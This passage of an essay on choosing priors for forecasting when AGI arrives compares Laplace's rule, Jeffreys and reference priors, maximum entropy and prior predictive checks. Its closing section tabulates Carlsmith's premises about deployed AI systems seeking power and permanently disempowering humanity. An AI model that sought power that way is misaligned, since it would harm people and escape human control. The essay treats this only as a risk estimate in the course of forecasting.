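| One month | 99% | 95% |

With 64 years of data by 2020, the length of a trial barely affects the forecast. Laplace's rule gives a 19.5% chance of AGI by 2036 with two-year trials and 20.0% with monthly ones. The prior's early optimism still affects the forecast, because under Laplace's rule the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it has not arrived yet. A forecaster who had another reason for doubt at the outset, and so set the first-trial probability at 1 in 300, gets about 4% from the same record.

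A lower first-trial probability can also keep the forecast from depending on the length of a trial. Suppose, as Davidson does for illustration, that the chance of success in the first 20 years was 10%. With one virtual success, this requires a first-trial probability of 1 in 181 for yearly trials and 1 in 2,161 for monthly ones. Both give a 6.2% chance of AGI by 2036, because the forecaster has fixed the probability for the 20-year period and the trials only divide that period up.

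Laplace's rule also gives zero probability to the hypothesis that success will never come, however long the failures go on. Jeffreys wrote that the rule's predictions about unbroken runs did "not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace the first concrete alternative to a 1932 paper by Haldane, the British scientist after whom the Haldane prior is also named. Haldane gave some probability, say one half, to the hypothesis that success will never come, and spread the rest evenly over p. With a probability of one half, the chance of success next year after n failures is 1/(n + 2)², instead of Laplace's 1/(n + 2).

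This remedy has a drastic effect on the AGI forecast. After 64 failures, the probability that AGI is impossible rises from 50% to 98.5%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 0.3%. But the failures are such strong evidence for "never" only because the sole alternative, Laplace's flat prior, made early success nearly certain. If we start with 20% on "never" and use Laplace's prior for the rest, 64 failures raise the probability of "never" to 94%. If we replace Laplace's prior with one that has a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 instead of one half, the same failures raise it to 23%.

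### Why more failures do not settle the matter

Section 1's reassurance about priors was that data eventually overwhelm them. With a record of pure failure, this does not happen to the ratio between the estimates. Laplace's estimate for the next year divided by the Jeffreys estimate is

(2n + 2)/(n + 2)

The ratio of the two forecasters' estimates is 1 before the first trial, reaches 1.97 after 64 failures, and approaches 2 as n grows. More failures therefore widen the relative gap between the estimates, even as both approach zero. A single success would reduce the ratio to about 1.33, and ten to about 1.05.

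In an earthquake example, two methods give closer estimates with more past events. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) estimates the chance that Chile has no earthquake of magnitude 8 or more between mid-2022 and 2030. From the last three such earthquakes, Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 24% and a prior proportional to 1/rate gives 38%. From the last fourteen, Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 40% and the 1/rate prior gives 44%.

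Statisticians have long argued about which default prior to use for an event that has never occurred. The rule of three takes 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit on the chance of an event that has not occurred in n trials. For 64 years without AGI, that limit is 4.7% a year, compared with 4.5% from Laplace's prior and 2.9% from the Jeffreys prior. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found that among the common non-informative priors, only Laplace's and one named after Arnold Zellner agree with the rule. In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) also defends the uniform prior for trials with more than two possible outcomes, arguing that newer proposals behave badly when some counts are zero.

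This supports Laplace's prior only for someone who already trusts the rule of three. Tuyl and colleagues trace the rule to one frequentist limit and report that none of the other popular frequentist methods leads to it. An upper limit is also a poor test of a forecast, because it describes how high the yearly chance could plausibly be, while the 20% and the 11% depend on its average.

### Continuous time

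Sevilla and Erdil set out to remove the choice of trial length. They illustrate the problem with two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a region for ten years and want to estimate the chance of another decade without one. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. The answer approaches one half as the trials get shorter.

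Their solution replaces the yearly chance with a rate λ, the average number of events per year, in a process where events can occur at any moment. The probability of no event in T years is then e^(−λT). If the prior on λ is flat, the posterior after T empty years is T e^(−λT), and averaging over it gives

P(no event in the next t years) = T/(T + t)

If AGI does not arrive in the last weeks of 2026, AI research will have gone 70 years without it, counting from 1956. The formula then gives a 10/80, or 12.5%, chance of AGI in the following ten years.

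For a fixed observation period T, the Fisher information about λ is T/λ, so the Jeffreys prior is proportional to λ^(−1/2). The probability of no event in the next t years is then the square root of T/(T + t), which gives a ten-year chance of AGI of about 6.5%. The statistics blog Publishable Stuff (2014) favors this prior for counts of events because it works even when the count is zero.

Sevilla and Erdil started by requiring a prior that stays the same when the unit of time changes, which led them to 1/λ, the log-uniform prior of the previous section. But with no events, the posterior still has an infinite area near zero, and their formula gives the absurd result that no event will ever occur. They therefore add one virtual success, which gives the same T/(T + t) as a flat prior on λ. They support this result with two other derivations. One takes the limit of Laplace's rule as trials get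 shorter, and the other uses a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that gives more prior probability to shorter computer programs. Both assume that a success will come eventually.

The rule's result does not depend on the unit of time, because only the ratio of T to t enters the formula. But this holds for every prior proportional to a power of λ. With v virtual successes, the probability of no event is (T/(T + t))^v, which has no units for any v. Independence from the unit of time therefore gives no reason to prefer 12.5% to 6.5%, or to the 1.3% that follows from a tenth of a virtual success. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely.

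The early forecasts are also most optimistic in continuous time. As trials get shorter, the chance of AGI by 1966 under Laplace's rule approaches 100%. At T = 0, the time-invariant rule makes AGI certain within any period, however short. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there are good prior reasons to expect a long wait. They recommend an approach like Davidson's for anyone with relevant background information, and offer theirs for quick estimates.

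### The same record from a different experiment

The Fisher information is an average over data that might have occurred, so it depends on when the experiment would have stopped. The calculation above assumed that someone decided in advance to watch for a fixed number of years. Suppose instead that the plan was to keep trying until the first success. The expected number of years is then 1/p. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, show that the total information is the information from one trial multiplied by the expected number of trials:

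1/p × 1/(p(1 − p)) = 1/(p²(1 − p))

Its square root is p^(−1)(1 − p)^(−1/2), and *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes that the area under this curve near p = 0 is infinite. One success, meaning a year in which AGI arrives, would make the posterior proper. Failures only multiply the curve by powers of (1 − p), which are close to 1 near p = 0, so the area stays infinite. This prior therefore gives no forecast until AGI has arrived, when a forecast is no longer useful.

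Unfortunately, the second plan describes AI research better, since nobody at Dartmouth proposed to stop in 2020. One could combine the two plans by supposing that researchers stop at the first success or after M years, whichever comes first. The expected number of years is then (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p, and the prior is proper again. But the forecast now depends on how long researchers were willing to continue without success. The chance of AGI by 2036 is about 9% if M is 64 and about 6% if M is 640.

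Many Bayesians regard this as a serious defect. According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence that data provide about a parameter lies in the likelihood function, and the likelihood of 64 failures is (1 − p)^64 under either plan. But the statisticians George Box and George Tiao, as *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) reports, found the difference between the two inferences "much less surprising than the claim that they ought to agree". *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) offers some evidence for their view. When each type of experiment had its own Jeffreys prior, the stated probabilities matched the long-run frequencies much better than when the priors were swapped. This is a good reason to let the prior vary with the design in a laboratory that will run the experiment many times, but a much weaker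 reason to do so for a single history of AI research that nobody designed.

### Reference priors

Bernardo's reference priors, which maximise what the analyst can expect to learn from the data, have the same problem. When p is the only unknown, the reference prior is the Jeffreys prior, so it also depends on the stopping plan. The two differ in models with several parameters, where Sun and Berger say that Jeffreys's rule "can be seriously deficient". For a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation σ, Jeffreys's general rule gives a prior proportional to 1/σ², while the reference prior is proportional to 1/σ.

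In such models the reference prior usually changes with the quantity of interest. The underlying difficulty, as Wang, Nott and colleagues (2016) state in *Using history matching for prior choice*, is that no prior is non-informative for every function of the parameters at once. Suppose a planner wants the chance that AGI arrives within ten years and that a software intelligence explosion follows. Independent flat priors on the chance of AGI by then and on the chance that an explosion follows it give a 33% probability that the chance of both is below one in ten. A flat prior on the chance of both gives 10%.

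In *Reference Analysis*, Bernardo accepts that the prior depends on the quantity of interest, and presents reference priors as a collection of agreed standards, one for each problem. A planner would then need one prior for the date of AGI and perhaps another for the chance of an explosion soon after it, even though both questions concern the same model and data. Clarke and Wasserman, in *Noninformative Priors and Nuisance Parameters*, studied this conflict and looked for a compromise by adding a penalty term to the expected gain in knowledge about the quantity of interest. The forecaster still has to name that quantity first, so the prior still depends on what the planner cares about.

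### Ignorance, convention or belief

Kass and Wasserman distinguish between rule-based priors as representations of ignorance and as conventions adopted for convenience. The first reading does not fit the numbers for 1956. A 91% chance of AGI by 1966 amounts to odds of ten to one, and no one who was merely ignorant about AI would have bet at those odds. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) makes a similar point about the Jeffreys prior. Statisticians choose it because it gives the same results on every scale and performs well over repeated use, but hardly anyone believes that extreme chances are so much more likely than moderate ones.

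The rules are useful as conventions because a forecaster can apply Laplace's rule in a minute, and anyone else can check the result and compare it with forecasts of other events. But people have to agree on a convention, and statisticians have at least two standard choices, which differ by a factor of two. Forecasters would also have to agree on which stopping plan to assume.

Berger, who defends what he calls objective Bayesian analysis, acknowledges that part of the case for the word "objective" is sociological. "Reference", "default" and "conventional" would also describe these priors, but in his view none of those words carries the same weight outside statistics. For a forecast of AGI, that weight is a drawback, because a minister who hears that an objective method gives 20% is unlikely to ask about the virtual successes assumed in the prior.

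The more substantial defence is that default priors have a good record over repeated use, as in Berger's medical example. We can check this for Laplace's rule by applying it to other events that had never happened before. Davidson restates the case against the rule in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, using examples of such events. Applied in 1950, just after a second country acquired nuclear weapons, the rule gives a 50% chance of nuclear war within the year. Applied in 2003, it gives a 50% chance that the Gherkin, a newly finished London office tower, will collapse in its first year. In Davidson's experience, the rule's errors are nearly always overestimates like these, although that is an impression and not a systematic count. The rule does better where a long record is the main evidence, such as in estimating how long Christianity will last.

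Subjective Bayesians reply that forecasters should include what they know in the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for this in cases like AGI, where an event has never occurred and different non-informative priors give conflicting advice. It also warns that a non-informative prior chosen to be conservative can backfire when the result is used to make a decision, and concludes that it is better to be candid than conservative. The objection is that candid people disagree, and that a prior based on opinion can be chosen to please an audience. Davidson's range for the first-trial probability rests on judgements that Davidson calls highly subjective, and other people using the same framework would get different numbers.

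Still, the warning about conservatism has some force in safety planning. A planner who worries about having too little time to build safeguards might adopt Laplace's rule as the cautious choice because it gives the higher chance of AGI by 2036, while one who worries about raising a false alarm might choose the Jeffreys prior because it gives the lower chance. But if the first planner then uses Laplace's rule to decide whether safety institutions must last for centuries, it is the less cautious choice, because as of 2020 it gives a 39% chance that AGI is more than a century away, compared with 63% under the Jeffreys prior.

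## Maximum-entropy priors for the date of AGI

Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior derive a distribution of arrival dates from a yearly chance of AGI. A forecaster can also set a prior directly on the arrival date, and the best-known rule for doing so is Edwin Jaynes's maximum-entropy method. The advice that someone unsure about AGI should spread their probability widely is based on an informal version of this method.

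In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) noted that decision theory leaves the choice of prior open. Yet once analysts have settled the statistical model, the data and the loss function, the choice among admissible decisions depends only on the prior. Jaynes proposed maximum entropy as one step towards making that prior less arbitrary.

### Jaynes's rule

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For n possibilities with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

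H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

The entropy of a probability distribution over n possibilities is zero when one possibility has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log n, when all are equally likely. In the example with three growth rates for a capability index, the prior of one third each has an entropy of 1.58 bits (using logarithms to base 2), and the posterior after a year of data has 1.39 bits.

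Under Jaynes's rule, a forecaster writes down what they know as constraints and then chooses the highest-entropy distribution that meets them. On this view, any other choice would assume something the forecaster does not know. If the only constraint is the list of possibilities, the rule gives them equal probabilities, as Laplace did.

Suppose the forecaster also knows that the expected growth rate is 10 points a year. The highest-entropy distribution that meets this constraint makes each probability proportional to e^(−λg), where g is the growth rate and λ is the number that makes the mean 10. It gives about 44% to growth of 5 points, 35% to 10 and 22% to 20. Putting all the probability on 10 would also meet the constraint, but with zero entropy.

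With AGI 60 points away, those growth rates imply waits of 12, 6 or 3 years. A colleague with much the same knowledge might instead specify an expected wait of six years, the time needed at 10 points a year. The rule then assigns probabilities of 22% to 12 years, 35% to 6 and 44% to 3. The chance of AGI in three years has doubled because the colleague averaged years instead of points. One contributor to the online discussion *The Principle of Maximum Entropy* says the method's subjectivity lies in this choice of which statistics to use.

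For a continuous quantity, such as the number of years t until AGI, an integral replaces the sum:

h = −∫ p(t) log p(t) dt

If the forecaster knows only a lower and an upper limit, the highest-entropy distribution is uniform between them. If t must be positive and the forecaster knows its mean, the distribution is exponential, and its density falls by the same proportion every year. If the forecaster knows the mean and variance, and the quantity can take any value, positive or negative, the distribution is normal.

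### Why continuous entropy needs a base measure

The continuous formula for entropy depends on the scale used to measure time. A uniform distribution from 0 to 40 years has an entropy of log 40 if we count in years and log 480 if we count in months. Changing units doesn't affect how distributions rank, because it shifts every distribution's entropy by the same amount. But changing from years to the logarithm of years can reverse the ranking. For example, between 1 and 100 years, a uniform distribution has a higher entropy than a log-uniform one when measured in years (4.60 versus 3.83, using natural logarithms), but a lower entropy when measured in log years (0.94 versus 1.53).

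The remedy is to compute entropy relative to a base measure m(t), which states how much weight each stretch of time has before any constraint applies:

h = −∫ p(t) log(p(t)/m(t)) dt

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple points out that the familiar entropy formulas are special cases that leave the base measure unstated. The discrete formula gives each possibility a weight of one, and the continuous formula gives equal weight to equal intervals.

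This relative entropy is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Maximising it therefore means choosing the distribution closest to the base measure that meets the constraints. Dalrymple would rename the rule "the principle of minimum updating". Bayes' rule is a special case. If the base measure is an exponential distribution and the new constraint is that AGI did not arrive in the first five years, the closest distribution gives those years zero probability and rescales the rest, as Bayes' rule does.

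With no constraints, the maximum-entropy distribution is the base measure itself, so any distribution has maximum entropy if it is chosen as the base measure. A forecaster therefore needs something very like a prior before Jaynes's rule can produce one. As Dalrymple puts it, maximum entropy expresses minimum confidence only to the extent that the base measure makes sense as a prior.

Jaynes knew that continuous problems needed a further principle, and he looked for it in symmetry, as he did with Bertrand's chord problem. Dalrymple doubts that symmetry can help with dates. We can relabel the cards in a shuffled deck without changing what we know about them, but reversing the order of the years changes the problem.

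Equal weights for every future year add up to infinity, so no distribution has the highest entropy. Stretching a uniform distribution from 40 years to 400 raises the entropy and cuts the chance of AGI within three years from 7.5% to 0.75%, and a forecaster can keep stretching it without limit. Dalrymple considers stopping at the largest number a standard 64-bit computer format can hold, which is more than 10^308. That makes the prior proper but leaves almost no probability for the next billion years.

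A reader suggested treating each binary digit of an unknown number between 0 and 1 as equally likely to be 0 or 1, which gives a uniform distribution over that interval. Dalrymple answered that each binary digit cuts the interval in half, so a forecaster who chooses binary digits has already chosen the uniform base measure.

### Three forecasts with a mean of about 20 years

Three forecasters could each claim to have followed Jaynes's maximum-entropy rule, and each expect to wait about 20 years for AGI, yet give probabilities of AGI within the next three years that differ by a factor of three.

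| Distribution of years to AGI | Constraint | Base measure | Within 3 years | Median | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 40 | Limits of 0 and 40 | Equal weight for each year | 7.5% | 20 years | 0% |
| Exponential | Positive, with a mean of 20 | Equal weight for each year | 14% | 14 years | 14% |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 100 | Limits of 1 and 100 | Equal weight for each doubling | 24% | 10 years | 20% |

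Of the three forecasts, the log-uniform one assigns the most probability to both the earliest and the latest arrival dates, so it is the most alarming for a planner who fears early AGI.

The constraints differ as well as the base measures. If we keep the limits of 1 and 100 years and change only the base measure, giving equal weight to each year instead of each doubling, the chance of AGI within three years falls from 24% to 2%.

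Forecasters can also move an assumption from the base measure into the constraints. If we claim to know both the limits and that the average of log t is log 10, the log-uniform distribution has maximum entropy relative to a base measure that weights all years equally. Someone who rejects the log scale is unlikely to accept that we know this average.

The exponential forecast implies that the chance of AGI is about 5% in every year, whatever has happened before, so the forecaster learns nothing from years without AGI. After ten such years, the chance of AGI in the next three is still 14%, whereas it has risen to 10% under the uniform forecast and fallen to 11% under the log-uniform forecast. A forecaster who claimed to know only the average wait is therefore certain of the yearly chance, which Laplace and Jeffreys treated as unknown.

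The mean is hard to know because it depends heavily on how likely distant dates are. If we extend the log-uniform forecast to 1,000 years, the chance of AGI within three years falls only to 16%, but the mean rises from about 21 years to 145. A colleague who heard only the new mean and applied Jaynes's rule would put the three-year chance at 2%.

Percentiles are more useful constraints. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Ord uses the term for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. With these percentiles as constraints, the chance of transformative AI within five years is 19% if we weight years equally and 25% if we weight doublings equally. Ord's own figure is about one in five. The base measure makes less difference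 here because Ord's percentiles already determine more of the distribution.

### Objections from philosophy and statistics

Maximum entropy has an excellent record in physics, but physicists have information that AGI forecasters lack. According to the same discussion of the principle, physicists know from theory which statistic to constrain, namely average energy. *The zen of maxent as a generalization of Bayes updates* explains that some randomly jostled systems converge to the maximum-entropy distribution, so a physicist can follow a particle and estimate its average energy. No theory supplies the mean arrival date of AGI, and there will be only one arrival to observe.

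The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld (1986), in *Entropy and Uncertainty*, examined whether the maximum-entropy method agrees with Bayesian reasoning. The two are equivalent if the Bayesian starts from a uniform prior and every constraint sets the probability of some event to 0 or 1, which amounts to learning whether the event happened. Seidenfeld's other three results concern the failure to extend this equivalence. The equivalence result does not cover a constraint such as "the expected wait is 20 years".

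Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, restated here with AGI dates, shows how odd the results can be. A forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027–2033, 25% in 2034–2040 and 50% after 2040. The forecaster then learns only that, if AGI arrives by 2040, it is three times as likely to arrive in 2034–2040 as in 2027–2033. This seems to have no bearing on whether AGI arrives by 2040, but the smallest possible update lowers the probability that it does from 50% to 47%.

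If the report had favoured the earlier seven years instead, the probability would also have dropped to 47%. A forecaster who expected one report or the other would therefore know in advance that the probability would fall, and could not explain why they had not lowered it already. Bayesian updating avoids this problem because the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, always equals the prior.

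*The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* defends the method, arguing that its opponents apply assumptions of independence improperly. The defence has some force, since the intuition that the probability should stay at 50% is itself an assumption about where the news came from. Bayes' rule gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2040 if the forecaster's evidence is a third as likely under arrival in 2027–2033 as otherwise, and a 67% chance if it is three times as likely under arrival in 2034–2040 as otherwise. Both kinds of evidence produce the same three-to-one odds in favour of 2034–2040 over 2027–2033. This also counts against using maximum entropy here, because the constraint leaves out the information needed to choose between 40% and 67%.

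Neapolitan and Jiang raised a related complaint, giving an example in which maximising entropy conflicts with updating on reasonable prior beliefs. *On an objective basis for the maximum entropy principle*, a reply, argues that the maximum-entropy answer to their example has the stronger objective basis, which comes from information theory, and questions their Bayesian analysis.

The best-known result of this kind is a counting argument. If a thousand AI programmes each grow at 5, 10 or 20 points a year, with an average of 10, the great majority of the possible assignments of rates to programmes are close to the split of 44%, 35% and 22% that Jaynes's rule produced. The argument is good if every assignment deserves equal weight, but equal weight is again a base measure. The argument also fits a large collection of programmes better than the single date on which AGI arrives.

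### The argument that doubt makes AGI later

Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) brought entropy into the debate about AGI dates. It mainly criticizes a forecast by the funder Open Philanthropy, which used comparisons with biology and had a median of about 2050. In the dialogue, a character named Humbali tells Yudkowsky, who expects AGI sooner, that earlier forecasts concentrate more probability in each year and so have lower entropy. Humbali argues that, to the extent that Yudkowsky might be wrong, the forecast should move towards maximum entropy and so have a later median.

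The argument fails even if we accept equal weight for each year. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive in 10 to 20 years has a median of 15 years. If they become less sure and spread the probability evenly from 0 to 20 years, the entropy rises but the median falls to 10 years.

Yudkowsky replies in the dialogue that Humbali's principle proves too much. Suppose a forecaster reasons that humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, and so sets the median another 50,000 years away. This forecast has far more entropy than Humbali's own, yet it implies roughly 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next 1,000 years. (The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives 98%.) Humbali has to admit that anyone who said this would sound overconfident.

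Humbali then switches to a different standard, claiming that a forecast spread over the next century with a median 30 years away is "about as uncertain as anybody could possibly be". The more other forecasters doubt their own models, Humbali argues, the further they should move towards it. Yudkowsky answers that this forecast is one more guess among many, and that a forecaster who allows for error in both directions has already expressed doubt.

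According to Dalrymple's analysis, Humbali first measured entropy relative to equally weighted years, as if shifting a forecast earlier or later made no difference to it. When this led to the absurd median of 50,000 years, Humbali switched to a base measure that was Humbali's own prior, shaped by the opinions of respected acquaintances. Every other forecast has lower entropy relative to that base measure, so Humbali could call anyone who disagreed overconfident. Dalrymple grants that a community could adopt such a standard coherently, for instance by making people who depart from the median opinion bet on their views. But the standard would then be a social convention, without the authority of mathematics.

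Yudkowsky had invited readers to find the flaw themselves, and some proposed other ways to respond to doubt. One was to make no further adjustment, because a probability distribution already includes the forecaster's uncertainty. Another was for a forecaster who discovers a mistake to return to what they believed before making it, which could move the forecast date earlier or later.

One commenter divided mistakes into three kinds: misreading the evidence, miscalculating its implications, and failing to think of the right hypothesis. The first two call for moving back towards the prior, which the commenter thought should be a simplicity prior, one that gives more probability to simpler accounts of the world. The third calls for asking what the overlooked hypotheses probably have in common.

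A simplicity prior is preferable because a maximum-entropy prior can make learning impossible. Suppose we give equal probability to every possible sequence of yearly successes and failures. Each year is then like the toss of a fair coin, and after 64 failures the chance of success next year is still one half. A simplicity prior gives more probability to sequences with a pattern, so past results affect the forecast. It is still partly arbitrary, because what counts as simple depends on the language in which we describe the hypotheses.

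### When a wider forecast is justified

A forecaster who doubts their model can still have good reason to widen the forecast. The usual way is to mix in a fallback distribution:

P(new) = (1 − w) × P(model) + w × P(fallback)

Suppose w, the probability that the model is badly wrong, is 20%, and the fallback is the log-uniform distribution from 1 to 100 years. If the model is an exponential with a mean of 5 years, mixing in the fallback lowers the chance of AGI within three years from 45% to 41% and moves the median from 3.5 years to 4. If the mean is 50 years, mixing raises the three-year chance from 6% to 9% and moves the median from 35 years to 29. The direction of the change depends on the fallback, so the forecaster must defend the choice of fallback.

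Eli Lifland offered such a defence in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model simulates how AI automates its own development, and with Lifland's inputs its median date for the full automation of coding was late 2030. Lifland moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and possible shortages of data. Lifland based the argument on experience with an earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone. Lifland had forecast 2030 instead, and by late 2025 the later date looked better. Lifland made a smaller correction for unknown flaws this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

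Lifland also did not assume that uncertainty always favours slower progress. Lifland judged that unknown flaws again pointed towards slower progress after the automation of coding, but that other omissions, such as the automation of hardware research, mattered more. Lifland therefore raised the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%.

A year later, the adjustment to the date looks like a mistake. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI is now speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given a speed-up that large by November 2026 less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI that can fully automate AI research, a more demanding milestone than automated coding, in 2027 unless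 developers deliberately slow down. The 2025 model did need more allowance for error, but mostly toward earlier dates. One previous forecast that had come out too early was weak evidence that the next would too.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a similar hedge. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend in AI capabilities since 2024 would last or give way to the older, slower one, and Todd often forecast a point halfway between them. Progress stayed on the faster trend. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, Todd expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September. Unlike a midpoint forecast, a mixture of the two trends would have given each its own share of the probability, and so kept a substantial chance on the path that AI took.

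Ord makes the strongest case for a wide forecast, and bases it on expert disagreement rather than entropy. Well-informed people from different fields disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, and a forecaster who adopts a narrow range must assume that few of them see the matter more clearly than the forecaster does. Ord suggests that it would be reasonable to mix the forecasts of three experts with very different medians. The resulting forecast is wide in both directions. Ord's own forecast gives a 10% chance to the next three years and 10% to dates more than a century away.

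The choice of experts then serves as a base measure, and experts can make the same error. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds more important open problems.

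## Checking what a prior implies about the outcomes that matter

Statisticians recommend a prior predictive check, which means calculating what a prior implies about outcomes before relying on it. For example, nobody can tell without a calculation that Laplace's flat prior gave AGI a 91% chance of arriving in the first decade of research, or that three simple priors on r give accelerating progress chances of 81%, 58% and 33%.

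The forecaster starts by listing the outcomes that a planner cares about, such as AGI within three years. A computer then draws a value for each parameter from its prior, runs the model with those values and records which outcomes occur. After many runs, the probability of an outcome under the prior is roughly

P(outcome) ≈ runs in which it occurs / all runs

With 10,000 runs, the standard error of the estimated probability is at most half a percentage point. Finally, the forecaster judges whether anyone who knows the subject would defend that probability. If nobody would, the prior or the model has to change.

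Gelman and colleagues, who reanalysed the survey of attractive parents, ask: "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?" *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) points out that people can often answer this more easily than they can judge a prior on an abstract parameter. *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (2020), for example, checks an epidemic model's priors against loose limits from medical knowledge, such as a recovery time between half a day and 30 days, and then simulates how many students would be ill in bed each day.

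A prior that is flat in the parameters is generally not flat in the outcome. One reason is that changing scale can stretch some intervals more than others. Another is that a model which adds, multiplies or divides its parameters favours the outcomes that many combinations produce. For example, each number from 1 to 6 is equally likely on a single die, but with two dice a total of 7 is six times as likely as a total of 2, because six combinations add up to 7 and only one adds up to 2.

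### A gap and a rate of progress

Suppose that AI software and hardware together must improve by 1 to 10 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before AGI arrives, and that they improve by 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude a year. These numbers are invented. A forecaster puts a flat prior on the number of orders of magnitude still to go and another on the yearly rate of progress, s.

In three years, AI advances by 3s orders of magnitude. The chance that this closes the gap is (3s − 1)/9, the share of the gap's range that lies below 3s. Because this formula is linear in s, the overall chance depends only on the average value of s. A flat prior on s has an average of 1.25, which gives a 31% chance of AGI within three years.

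A colleague might instead consider how many years each order of magnitude takes. The limits are again 0.5 and 2, since half an order of magnitude per year is the same as two years per order of magnitude. A flat prior on this scale lowers the average of s to 0.92 and the three-year chance to 20%. A log-uniform prior gives a three-year chance of 25% on either scale.

| Prior on the speed of progress | AGI within one year | Within three years | After more than ten years |
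|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in orders per year | 3.7% | 31% | 9% |
| Log-uniform | 2.5% | 25% | 15% |
| Flat in years per order | 1.4% | 20% | 23% |

The priors differ most, in relative terms, about very early and very late arrival. A sensible person could defend any of these numbers, so the check cannot settle which of these priors to use, though it does rule out some others. Suppose the forecaster had put the flat prior on the size of the gap as a multiple, from 10 to 10 billion, instead of on the number of orders of magnitude. The chance of AGI within three years would then have been about 1 in 100,000, which hardly anyone who allowed for a gap as small as a factor of ten would defend.

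### A wide prior on log-odds

Many statistical models describe a probability p by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any real value. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 4.6 mean 99%. A forecaster with no idea whether a software intelligence explosion will follow the automation of AI research might put a normal prior on the log-odds, centred on 0, with a cautiously wide standard deviation of 10.

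This prior puts about 65% of its weight on probabilities below 1% or above 99%, and only 17% on probabilities between 10% and 90%. The forecaster meant to express ignorance, but the prior amounts to a belief that the outcome is probably either nearly impossible or nearly certain. It also makes the forecaster learn too fast. If several laboratories automated their research and the first had an explosion, the forecaster's probability of an explosion at the second would rise from 50% to 92%. Laplace's rule would raise it to 67%.

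Making the standard deviation very small doesn't solve the problem, because the prior then becomes a firm belief that the probability is close to 50%. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of prior to illustrate that neither extreme is non-informative. A flat prior on p has a standard deviation of about 1.8 in log-odds.

The problem gets worse when a model has many inputs. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, simulated a model that predicts a yes-or-no result from several yes-or-no inputs. They gave the effect of each input a modest prior, normal with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. With two inputs, the share of "yes" results varied widely between simulated datasets. With 15 inputs, the share clustered near 0% or 100%. To avoid this, an analyst has to tighten the prior on each effect as the number of inputs grows, or set a prior on the outcome first and work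 back to the parameters.

### Five steps or five routes

Suppose that a catastrophe requires five steps, and that a forecaster puts an independent flat prior on the probability of each. The average probability of a step is one half, so the expected probability of the catastrophe is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. The forecaster would also be more than 99.9% sure that the probability of the catastrophe is below one half, despite claiming to know nothing about any of the steps.

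Now suppose there are five independent routes to catastrophe, any one of which is enough. With the same flat priors, the chance of avoiding all five is 3%, so the chance of catastrophe is 97%. The forecaster has the same knowledge as before, and only the structure of the argument has changed.

These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If the five steps share a single unknown probability p with a flat prior, the average of p^5 is 1/6, so the chance of completing all five rises from 3% to 17%. With the same shared probability, the chance that at least one of five routes succeeds falls from 97% to 83%. Sharing one probability makes sense when the same unknown fact, such as how hard AI systems are to control, makes every step easier or every step harder.

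The best-known AI forecast with this structure is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He used six premises, each conditional on the ones before:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at reasonable cost, highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% |
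| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 5%, an estimate he raised to more than 10% in 2022. Flat priors on all six would have given 1.6%, so the 5% does reflect his opinions about the premises, but it is very sensitive to them. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises gives 12%, and subtracting ten gives 2%. With Carlsmith's own low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

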